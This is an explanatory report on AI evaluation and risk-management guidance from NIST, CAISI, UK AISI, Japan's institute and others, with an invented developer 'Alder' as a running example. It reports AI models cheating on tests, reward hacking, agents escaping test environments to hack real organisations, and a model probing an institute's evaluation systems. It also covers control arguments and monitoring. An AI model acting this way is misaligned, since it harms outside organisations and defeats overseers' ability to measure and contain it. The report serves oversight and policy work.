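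CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises testers to review transcripts, the full records of what a model did, with the help of other AI models, because people can't read them all. CAISI gives its AI reviewers the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and combines the judgments of several reviewers. It began with reviewers that flagged too much, and staff then checked the flagged cases by hand and refined the instructions.

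CAISI also asks testers to prevent cheating by closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly. Its own rules had been poor. On CVE-Bench it had forbidden models to look up more details of the flaw they were meant to exploit, although it thought it reasonable for them to download the source code, as human researchers do. The new rule allows the source code and forbids ready-made attacks. CAISI also warns the model that an attempt will count as a failure if it takes down the server by any means other than exploiting the intended flaw. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, and in cyber tests it lets models install software and visit a list of approved sites.

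It is difficult to decide whether to give the model internet access during a test. An attacker would have it, so a test without it may understate the danger, but a test with it may measure how well the model searches for answers. It is also difficult to decide how to score a model that cheats. For example, a model asked to crash a server by exploiting a flaw might flood the server instead. It has not shown that it can exploit the flaw, but it has still crashed the server. If the purpose is to judge danger, it would be sensible to report the score both with and without such cases.

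### Two meanings of accuracy

Suppose a tester has controlled all of this, and a model always solves 60 of the 100 questions in a benchmark and never solves the other 40. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, distinguishes two meanings of the model's accuracy, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these 100 questions. It is 60 per cent, with no uncertainty, because the model would get the same score every time.

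Generalized accuracy is the share of questions the model would solve in the whole population of similar questions from which these 100 came. On a different 100, the model might have solved 55 or 66. An evaluator can estimate this uncertainty by scoring each question 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it didn't. The standard deviation of the scores is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. Dividing it by the square root of the number of questions, which is 10, gives a standard error of 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either way, from about 50 to 70 per cent.

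If a company's threshold is that the model can solve 65 per cent of such questions, this result can't show whether the model has reached it. A report that gives only the 60 per cent would wrongly suggest that the model is safely below the threshold. To bring the top of the interval down to 65 per cent, the tester would need about 370 questions, assuming the score stayed at 60 per cent.

Running the same 100 questions again wouldn't help with this model, though it would with some others. Let *n* be the number of questions and *k* the number of times the model attempts each one. Let *B* be the variance between questions, meaning how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to the next, and *W* the average variance within a question, meaning how much its results differ between attempts at the same one. Then:

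- (standard error of benchmark accuracy)² = *W* / (*n* × *k*)
- (standard error of generalized accuracy)² = *B* / *n* + *W* / (*n* × *k*)

More attempts reduce only the terms that contain *W*. *W* is zero for the first model, whereas *B* is zero for a second model that has a 60 per cent chance on every question.

| Standard error, in percentage points | Always solves the same 60 | Has a 60% chance on each question |
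|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, 1 attempt per question | 0 | 4.9 |
| Benchmark accuracy, 10 attempts per question | 0 | 1.5 |
| Generalized accuracy, 1 attempt per question | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Generalized accuracy, 10 attempts per question | 4.9 | 1.5 |

The second model may be more dangerous than the first, even though an average of 60 per cent after ten attempts at each question would put it clearly below the 65 per cent threshold. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try three times would succeed on 94 per cent of the tasks with the second model. With the first, the extra attempts wouldn't help, and the attacker would still succeed on only 60 per cent. A tester who runs each question once can't tell the models apart. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in their study, want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs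 mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty.

In the full AI 800-3 report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for fitting an explicit statistical model to the results instead of only averaging them. They use generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the log-odds of a correct answer are the ability minus the difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 1 would have a 73 per cent chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27 per cent chance on one of difficulty 2. The regression treats the difficulties as draws from a wider population and estimates them from all the AI models' answers together.

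NIST tried this on the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. The regression gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as ordinary averages did, with narrower intervals. It also revealed patterns that averages don't show. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, how hard a question was for the models had little to do with the difficulty its writers had assigned. The models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, but on one set they were more consistent from one attempt to the next, and their failures were concentrated in particular questions.

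The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties, which testers can only partly check. Both methods also treat the questions as a fair sample of a wider population, which is doubtful for dangerous abilities. Alder's 40 practice networks, for example, were not drawn at random from the networks of mid-sized firms. An interval of 50 to 70 per cent accounts for chance in which questions were included, but not for the possibility that all of them are easier than real tasks.

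### What a report should disclose

NIST asks evaluators to say which accuracy they mean and what assumptions their analysis makes. Under the AI 800-2 draft, they should also give an interval or a standard error and limit their claims to what the benchmark tested. The draft suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. In the example, an evaluator following this guidance could write, "The model solved 60 of 100 questions in each of ten runs, and we estimate that it would solve between 50 and 70 per cent of similar questions."

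Sharing transcripts has already proved useful. The public archive for SWE-bench holds logs from many testers, and after somebody discovered a loophole in the benchmark, others checked the logs to see which scores it had affected. CAISI learned from other testers' transcripts that they had run the benchmark without internet access. CAISI had run it with access, so the scores weren't comparable.

Transcripts of a test on biological weapons are too sensitive to publish in full, and releasing them would spoil the questions for later use. CAISI suggests that testers who can't publish everything release a representative part, or at least describe their settings and how they checked for cheating. The Princeton researchers would report the worst results alongside the averages, because a wrongly formatted answer and a deleted database lower an average equally.

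### Measuring what people can do with a model

Safety frameworks usually set thresholds by what people could do with a model's help, such as whether a novice could make a weapon. A benchmark gives only indirect evidence of this. The network leaves uplift studies out of its guide, and CAISI staff had listed how to measure uplift in laboratory work among the field's open questions. NIST is trying to fill the gap with SP 2400-801. The draft's recommendations could still change considerably, but the main steps of an uplift study are the same as in any randomised trial.

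The tester first chooses a comparison group to show what people could do without the new model. This is usually people with access to the web but no AI. The tester can instead use people with an older model that anyone can download, to measure what releasing the new model would add. Companies will be tempted to choose the second group because it makes the measured increase smaller. If each of five releases adds 5 percentage points to the success rate and the company compares each one only with its predecessor, none reaches a 20-point threshold, although together they add 25 points.

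Next, a computer assigns people to the groups at random. If participants could choose, the most enthusiastic or skilled might pick the model, and the tester would wrongly attribute their better results to it. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Participants will know whether they have the model, but the people who judge their work need not.

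The outcome has to be something a judge can recognise, and the tester should choose it before seeing any data. Otherwise it is easy to measure ten things and report the one that came out best. If few people are likely to finish the whole task, the tester can also record how far each person got.

The number of participants determines the trial's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. If the true success rates are 10 per cent without the model and 30 per cent with it, a trial with 30 people in each group, like Alder's, would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Alder would need about 60 people in each group to reach the customary 80 per cent chance. Smaller effects need far larger trials, and a trial with low power will often find no significant difference even when the model helps.

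Finally, the tester compares the groups as the computer assigned them, including people who dropped out. Excluding them can bias the result, because people who leave one group may differ from those who leave the other.

These steps are standard in medicine, where a drug stays the same throughout a trial. Wani (2026), in *AI RCTs Are Booming*, points out that AI is hard to study this way because it evolves so fast and more and more people already use it. Rapid change makes results go out of date, and widespread use makes it hard to keep a comparison group free of AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a RAND working paper, and found methodological difficulties at every stage of such studies. The solutions practitioners are developing include standard libraries of tasks and infrastructure for tracking versions. Shared libraries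 would allow trials of different models to use the same tasks, and version tracking would allow readers to find out exactly which model and tools the participants had.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Two of the RAND authors also worked on the largest public trial of this kind in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the web alone. The developers' safety filters were off, so filter refusals can't explain the result.

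Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people judging success didn't know which group a participant was in. The researchers blocked AI models on the web group's computers, and in exit surveys only 4 of its 76 members reported using AI, all occasionally.

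Of those with the models, 4 of 77 (5.2 per cent) completed the central tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the web group. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models greatly reducing novices' chances of success or more than doubling them.

The trial was too small to distinguish between these possibilities. It would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6 per cent. With groups of 77 and 76, it had less than an even chance of detecting one.

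How reassuring the result is depends on how a company words its threshold. The interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 percentage points lower with the models to 7 points higher. Under a rule like Alder's, which requires a rise of 20 points, the trial clearly shows that the models were below the threshold. If the rule were instead that the model doubles a novice's chance of success, the trial would not settle whether the models met it. The ratio seems the better measure for rare and catastrophic acts, because a rise from 1 per cent to 3 per cent is only 2 points but triples the number of people who succeed.

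The secondary results suggest some benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of those with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with the models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant, but that comparison leaves out dropouts and is one of several that the researchers made. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models increased success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

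Participants' experience also suggests that the models helped modestly. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and participants who had the models had a lower opinion of them at the end than in the second week. The same generation of models had beaten experts on written biology tests, so a company that relied on those tests alone would have overestimated how much the models helped novices in 2025.

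A company can't learn much from this trial about the models of late 2026. The paper came out in February, about six months after the trial ended, and developers had released newer models by then. The participants were students with a fixed schedule and four hours of training in how to use AI. A determined person with a year to work, or with better prompting skills, might get more from the same model. A repeat with current models would need several hundred people to settle the question of doubling, and developers might replace those models before the results appeared.

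## Guidance on managing risk and responding to incidents

After a well-run trial, a developer knows roughly how dangerous its model is and has to decide what to do about it. American, British and Japanese institutes have published advice on that decision. Until 2026, most of it dealt with deliberate misuse. In October 2026, three American agencies added advice on AI agents that exceed their instructions unprompted.

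### NIST's guideline on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's guideline on misuse (AI 800-1), in July 2024 and a longer second draft in January 2025. Both are mainly for companies that develop "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously endanger public safety. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented.

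NIST sets seven objectives. Under each, it lists practices, advice on carrying them out, and records a company could use to show it had done so. The table gives one practice and one record for each objective in the second draft.

| Objective | One of the practices | A record of it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify possible misuse | Before training, list who might misuse the model and how | The list, and why the company thinks it is complete enough |
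| Plan | Match each expected capability with protections | The criteria for choosing the protections |
| Prevent unauthorised access, if necessary | Keep security in proportion to the danger | A summary of the security measures |
| Measure the risk | Have a "red team" of specialists try to get round the safeguards | The team's goal, expertise, time and success |
| Mitigate the risk before release | Change or delay a release if the risk is still too high | The basis for judging the risk acceptable |
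| Monitor and respond | Protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith | A policy of not suing them |
| Disclose | Publish regular transparency reports | The reports |

The recommended records make AI 800-1 more useful than a list of goals would be. In the invented Alder example, specialists got useful answers to 3 per cent of a set of forbidden requests. Readers can learn little from this figure without knowing how long the specialists had or what they knew about the filter. NIST advises companies to record the testing team's time and resources, and to give the team at least as much information as an attacker would have. If real attackers would have more time, the company should make the team's task easier to compensate.

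NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists what the institute added in response to comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft. The additions include appendices on evaluation methods, on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, along with advice for cloud providers, app stores and other businesses that handle a model after its developer. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF asked for, among other things, a mechanism for reporting misuse after release. The practice on handling such reports covered only reports from inside the company in the first draft, but the second draft extends it to reports from the public.

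NIST's list leaves out several changes that made the advice less demanding. The first draft advised companies to decide what level of risk they considered unacceptable for each kind of misuse, and to record these thresholds. The second draft instead advised them to match protections to capabilities. Under the first draft, Alder would have recorded its 20-point threshold, and anyone who saw the record could have compared it with the trial result. Under the second, Alder could record that a model with strong hacking skills gets a filter and account checks, and explain why it considers these adequate, but it would be harder to tell whether Alder had kept to that explanation than to a numerical threshold.

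This change is defensible because nobody can yet measure the risk of a rare catastrophe well enough to say whether it exceeds a given level, whereas testers can measure capabilities at least roughly. Companies' safety frameworks also largely match safeguards to capabilities. But the developers that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and NIST dropped the advice that would have helped outsiders judge whether they had set them well.

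The other changes are smaller and also leave more to the company's discretion. In the first draft, NIST told companies to rely on outside red teams that were "meaningfully independent from the model developer". In the second, independence is one factor to consider when choosing a team. NIST originally said a company could modify, delay or cancel a release it considered too risky, but the second draft mentions only modifying or delaying it. NIST kept the advice to halt development when a company can't adequately protect a dangerous model from theft. It first described the records as information that a company could share with the public or selected parties, and later said they could also be for internal use.

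NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for such guidelines. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The last event in the guideline's timeline on Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, is the close of a consultation.

AI 800-1 is fairly specific, and outsiders can check whether developers follow the parts that involve publishing something. Much of its advice would still help a developer, but the draft is almost two years old, is no longer current, and expressly leaves out accidental harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that developers would also need guidance on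 accidents and on misalignment, when a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

### From a claim to the evidence for it

UK AISI has gone further into one part of this subject, how a company can show that its safeguards are good enough. In February 2025 it published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, with a template for developers to fill in. It recommends five steps, which Alder might follow like this:

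1. **State what the safeguards must achieve.** Alder's framework limits useful answers to 5 per cent of a set of requests, but doesn't say how skilled or patient the attacker is. Alder now specifies a person with ordinary programming skills, an ordinary account and one month to spend.
2. **Describe the safeguards.** Alder lists its refusal training, its filter and its account checks, and says who will keep them working.
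3. **Collect evidence that they work.** The specialists' attempt is one piece of evidence. Alder adds a separate test of its monitoring and asks an outside team to repeat the main test, because two tests by the same people may miss the same weakness.
4. **Plan to check again after release.** Alder will repeat the tests every three months, and immediately if somebody publishes a new way round the filter.
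5. **Explain why all this is enough.** Alder has to connect the test results to its claim that the release is acceptably safe.

The last step calls for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The author starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test, and attaches evidence to each. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases, UK AISI has promoted them for AI since 2024, and OpenAI adopted them in 2026.

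In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer and colleagues, some of them at UK AISI, show how to do this with numbers. A red team first estimates how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. The developer then feeds this estimate into a model of how many attackers would make that effort and how much harm they would do. If Alder's main claim is that its release will cause fewer than 10 extra break-ins a year, a much simplified argument could run as follows.

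| Step in the argument | Number per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People who would try to use the model for a break-in | 1,000 | Police statistics |
| Those who would persist until they got round the safeguards | 100 | The red team needed 60 hours, and researchers guess that one person in ten would persist that long |
| Those whom Alder's monitoring would not stop | 25 | In a test, the monitoring caught three in four |
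| Extra successful break-ins | About 6 | In the trial, the model raised the success rate by 23 percentage points |

Without any safeguards, the same reasoning gives about 230 extra break-ins. The safeguards evidently help a great deal, but the table also shows that the final figure depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If half of the attackers persisted instead of a tenth, there would be about 29 extra break-ins. If the true uplift were 42 points, the top of the trial's confidence interval, there would be 10 or 11. A critic can now challenge the guess about persistence, which has the weakest evidence behind it, instead of arguing about whether Alder is a responsible company. Alder also has to defend its choice of 10, since no test can determine whether that number is right.

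A safety case can easily become a justification for a decision managers have already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that it was full of errors, largely because the people who wrote and checked it had assumed the Nimrod was safe. A frontier developer with a launch date has at least as strong a reason to assume its model is safe. The usual remedy is to have someone independent try to refute the case, and that person needs to see the evidence as well as the company's summary of it.

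UK AISI's advice is specific enough to follow, and its method will outlast a list of tests because it does not depend on what current models can do. But outsiders can see very little of the result unless the company publishes its safety case.

UK AISI and its collaborators have also sketched cases for other kinds of claim. In the simplest, an inability argument, the developer argues that a model is too weak to do serious harm. For cyberattacks, developers can no longer argue this about their best models. They can instead make a control argument, that their protections would stop a model even if it tried to do something its operators had not authorised. In one sketch from 2025, the evidence comes from a test in which a red team makes a model try to leak data, to see whether the developer's protections stop it. By late 2026, developers had learned that such protections often failed.

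### Agents that exceed their instructions

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reported that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes.

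In October, CAISSI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The ten practices are voluntary and follow the course of an incident in five stages:

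- **Prepare:** put technical controls in place, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring works and is secure.
- **Respond:** collect and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before the agents start work again.
- **Report:** coordinate with the people affected, notify the government, and share information with the public.

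Most of this would be familiar to any computer security team, and the agencies cite NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance throughout. The threat is new, however, because it comes from a system the company is running on purpose. The agencies tell developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. They also advise developers to plan their responses to particular scenarios, hold drills, and set up a way for outsiders to report that an agent has affected them.

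### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set. The limits may define the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

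Some invented events at Alder illustrate where the boundaries lie.

| Event | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that should attack a practice network attacks a supplier's real one | Control incident, and also a cybersecurity incident | Nobody told it to, and it compromised another system |
| An agent spends company money without permission | Control incident only | It broke its limits, but no computer system was its target |
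| Staff find that an agent could easily have reached the supplier's network, though it never did | Near-miss | An incident was reasonably foreseeable |
| An agent obeys an instruction that a criminal has planted on a web page, and leaks files | Cybersecurity incident | The agencies treat the planted instruction as an instruction |
| A customer asks for help with a break-in and gets it | Misuse | The customer directed it |

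These definitions improve on what NIST had in the spring. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, officials proposed two categories, attacks on AI systems and harms that result from AI (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*, workshop slides). The second required that somebody had suffered harm, so an agent that broke out of its limits but did no damage fitted neither category, although a developer would badly want to know about it. The October definition covers such an event, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

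The definitions still leave a lot to the developer's judgment. CAISI found that some models looked up the answers to hacking puzzles on the web during a test. If the testers had never forbidden this, a developer would have to decide whether the models breached an implicit limit and whether the breach was significant. One company might record dozens of control incidents where another records none. The model that tried to get into UK AISI's own evaluation systems is a much clearer case.

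The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave industry-wide severity scoring for future work. The number of incidents reported will be hard to compare across companies until there is a common scale, and the company that searches most thoroughly may well report the most incidents.

The agencies do not describe the problem consistently. In its press release, the NSA (2026) says that control incidents involve actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". A developer relying on this description might leave out an event that stayed within its own systems, although the guidance's definition includes such events. The NSA also urges every organisation that uses SI to adopt the practices, but the guidance is mainly for those that train and test agents, and a dental clinic with a chatbot, for example, has little need for ten practices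 for containing autonomous agents.

### Auditors, government and the public

Under the October guidance, developers should work with independent outside auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. These firms have more experience investigating break-ins, but the smaller organisations know more about how AI models behave under test. A developer could reasonably hire both. It matters more whether the auditors can examine the evidence freely and publish what they find, because a developer could otherwise withhold a critical audit.

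The agencies also advise companies to have people as well as AI systems test their controls before using them. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. According to Johnson, the agencies also want senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. This would make it harder for a company to blame an engineer for a decision that its leaders should have made.

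The three reporting practices differ in how easily outsiders can tell whether a company follows them. If a company notifies the government privately, the public won't know unless one of the two discloses it. An organisation attacked by an agent may detect the attack on its own, and can complain if the developer didn't notify it. Public reporting is the easiest to observe, but a company that reports no incidents may have had none, hidden them or failed to detect them. Developers could reduce this ambiguity by publishing a quarterly count of control incidents and near-misses, even when it is zero, along with the criteria they used.

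Voluntary reporting is weakest for the most embarrassing incidents. A developer that tells the public about an escape may face lawsuits and lose customers, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids both. In the European Union, the AI Act reduces this advantage by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The American agencies can only hope that enough companies report incidents to make those that don't look suspicious.

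The October guidance is the most current document on managing risk. The agencies produced it within months of the incidents and issued it as version 1.0, whereas AI 800-1 is still a draft more than two years after NIST first released it. The guidance's definitions are specific enough to debate, and developers can use its ten practices as a checklist. Its main weakness is that outsiders can observe little of what it recommends.

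### Japan's advice for organisations that use AI

Nine months earlier, the Japan AI Safety Institute had published its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) for organisations at the other end of the supply chain, which use AI in their business. These include small firms where one person handles security alongside other work. The institute assumes that incidents are inevitable, so it advises organisations to put more effort into noticing them and limiting the damage.

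It judges an organisation's readiness by two properties of its AI system. Observability is how well staff can follow what the system is doing and why. Controllability is how precisely they can limit the effects when it goes wrong. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to settle claims, and the system starts paying far too much:

- **Observable and controllable.** Staff see that the fault affects only storm claims, and they suspend those. This is the ideal.
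- **Observable but not controllable.** Staff can see the wrong payments going out but can't stop them.
- **Controllable but not observable.** Staff can't find the cause, so they shut down the whole system, and people with perfectly good claims have to wait.
- **Neither.** The insurer may learn of the problem from its bank.

The third case explains much of the institute's interest in the subject. American guidance for developers is mostly about stopping a dangerous agent quickly, but for a business that depends on AI, an unnecessary shutdown can be a serious loss.

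The Japanese definition of an AI incident also differs, covering behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what society or the organisation will tolerate. A chatbot that insults customers could qualify, although it would hardly be a control incident in the American sense. An agent that reads files outside its task would be a control incident if the breach were significant, but whether it counted as an AI incident in Japan would depend on the organisation's tolerance. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds that staff often mistake an AI incident for an ordinary cybersecurity incident at first, and discover AI's role only when they look for the cause.

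The two countries also seem to differ over how much to rely on AI when responding to incidents. The Japanese institute discusses using "AI as an Incident Judge", which would infer the cause of an incident and decide how to limit its effects. This could be much faster than waiting for a person, but it could go badly wrong if the judging system had the same weakness as the one that failed. The American agencies are more cautious about relying on AI to supervise AI.

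The Japanese document is the least specific guidance considered here. The Japan AI Safety Institute says it is not offering a list of best practices and expects more detailed guides to follow. No organisation could clearly fail to comply with it, and no outsider could check whether one had complied. The document is more useful for helping managers find out whether they could stop their claims system without closing the business.

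### What the NIST workshop found missing

NIST presented the Japanese book, among other resources, at its workshop on 14 May 2026, where it asked whether existing guidance on incidents was sufficient. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for this work in July 2025, so that emergency teams would be ready when AI systems failed. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, says in its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures.

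NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin that summarises the report, the main areas for future work are:

- an update of SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents;
- new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents;
- better monitoring and collection of evidence;
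- ways to share information about incidents;
- a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, the organisations that deploy their models, and users.

The October practices had already partly addressed the second and third of these when the report came out. Two other pieces of work that NIST and CAISI planned in May are still to come: an update to the advice on attacks against AI systems, and separate recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. Raunak and Cihon gave "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, as an example of malfunction, so control incidents seem to belong in the recommendations on misuse and malfunction.

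The division of responsibilities may be the hardest gap to close, because each organisation holds a different part of the evidence. Suppose a hospital uses an agent built on Alder's model to manage appointments, and the agent sends patients' records to a stranger. Alder knows how the model behaved in testing, the software company that built the agent has the logs, and only the hospital knows whose records they were. None of them can reconstruct the incident alone, and each has a reason to blame the others. Without agreed rules, they have to settle in their contracts who must keep logs and who must hand them over, and a single hospital has little power to demand either from a frontier developer.

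## How guidance can be used to check developers' commitments

Frontier developers have publicly promised to do much of what the institutes recommend. Outsiders can use an institute's guidance to decide what a vaguely worded promise requires and whether the developer has kept it.

### Five steps from a promise to a consequence

This kind of check has five steps: a company makes a general promise, someone publishes a criterion for keeping it, outsiders see evidence of what the company did, someone judges that evidence against the criterion, and the company gains or loses something as a result. The table shows how this could work for Alder, the invented developer.

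| Step | In Alder's case | What guidance can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Alder says it will manage severe cyber risk | Nothing, because only Alder can make the promise |
| Criterion | A 20-point threshold, with a rule for uncertain results | A method, and wording precise enough to fail |
| Evidence | A report on the trial with 60 novices | A list of what to publish |
| Judge | A journalist, a non-profit or an auditor | A description of who is qualified and independent |
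| Consequence | A bank buys a rival's model instead | Nothing |

Guidance helps most with choosing the criterion for judging whether a developer has kept a commitment. If Alder promises only to manage severe cyber risk, its executives and critics will each choose a criterion that supports their own view of the company. A guideline gives both sides a reference point that neither wrote, although developers do comment on the drafts.

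When a developer breaks a commitment, any consequences have to come from customers, investors, employees and legislators. California and the European Union now impose legal penalties for breaking some of these commitments, but elsewhere a company that does so mostly risks embarrassment.

Checking commitments also gives companies a reason to make them vague, because it is easier to catch a company breaking a precise commitment than a vague one. Evaluators therefore have to mark down vague commitments as well as broken ones.

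### A checklist for the promise on thresholds

In the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", in the UK government's words. Each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. A company could therefore keep the promise by setting a threshold that no model will ever reach, or by describing one so vaguely that nobody can tell whether a model has reached it.

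An institute could make this harder by publishing six questions to ask about any threshold:

1. Has the company stated the threshold?
2. Could two informed outsiders, given the same results, agree on whether a model had reached it?
3. Has the company named the test it will use?
4. Has it said when it will run the test?
5. Will it publish the result?
6. What must it do if a model reaches the threshold?

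The table applies these questions to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April.

| Question | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stated? | Yes, four thresholds | Yes, in four areas of risk |
| Measurable? | One of the four, roughly | Barely |
| Named test? | No | Only a type of test |
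| Timing? | A report every three to six months | Before a new model's first external release |
| Published result? | Yes, with redactions | No firm promise as of version 3.0 |
| Required response? | Some protections in any case, but a delay only in certain competitive conditions | Mitigation until Google judges the risk acceptable |

Anthropic's most measurable threshold concerns the automation of AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic counts progress as doubled if, for example, better hardware and algorithms make training about 81 times more effective over a period in which they would normally make it nine times more effective.

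The threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon is much looser. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make one. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI models raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, and informed readers could easily disagree about whether that is significant help.

Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about the evaluations that will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is understandable, because tests become too easy for new models within months. But a company that picks the test after seeing the model can pick one that produces the result it wants. Anthropic could reduce the suspicion that it has done this by naming, in each of its regular risk reports, the tests it will use for the next one.

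Google defines its critical levels as those at which models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" without mitigation. It runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to these levels, and sets "alert thresholds" that it does not disclose. Its definitions used to be more exact. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that version 2.0 of Google's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantially faster AI progress. Version 3.0 refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". They also found no commitment in version 3.0 to publish model cards, which describe a model and its tests, although Google does publish them.

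When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other companies' models can do. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models are already public with few safeguards. It also says that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". An outsider would find it very hard to show that Google had broken a rule like this.

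Both companies have published thresholds, so they have kept the 2024 promise in a weak sense. But the thresholds describe capabilities, and neither company says how much risk it would find intolerable. xAI came closer by setting its limit at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, according to Stelling and colleagues. That limit is still incomplete without a probability, since any capable model has some tiny chance of contributing to 100 deaths.

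The institutes could help most with making developers' commitments measurable and specifying which tests they will use. Once NIST finishes SP 2400-801, its guideline on uplift, a company could promise to run a trial using that method before each major release and publish the result within 30 days. The company would still have to decide what level of uplift is unacceptable.

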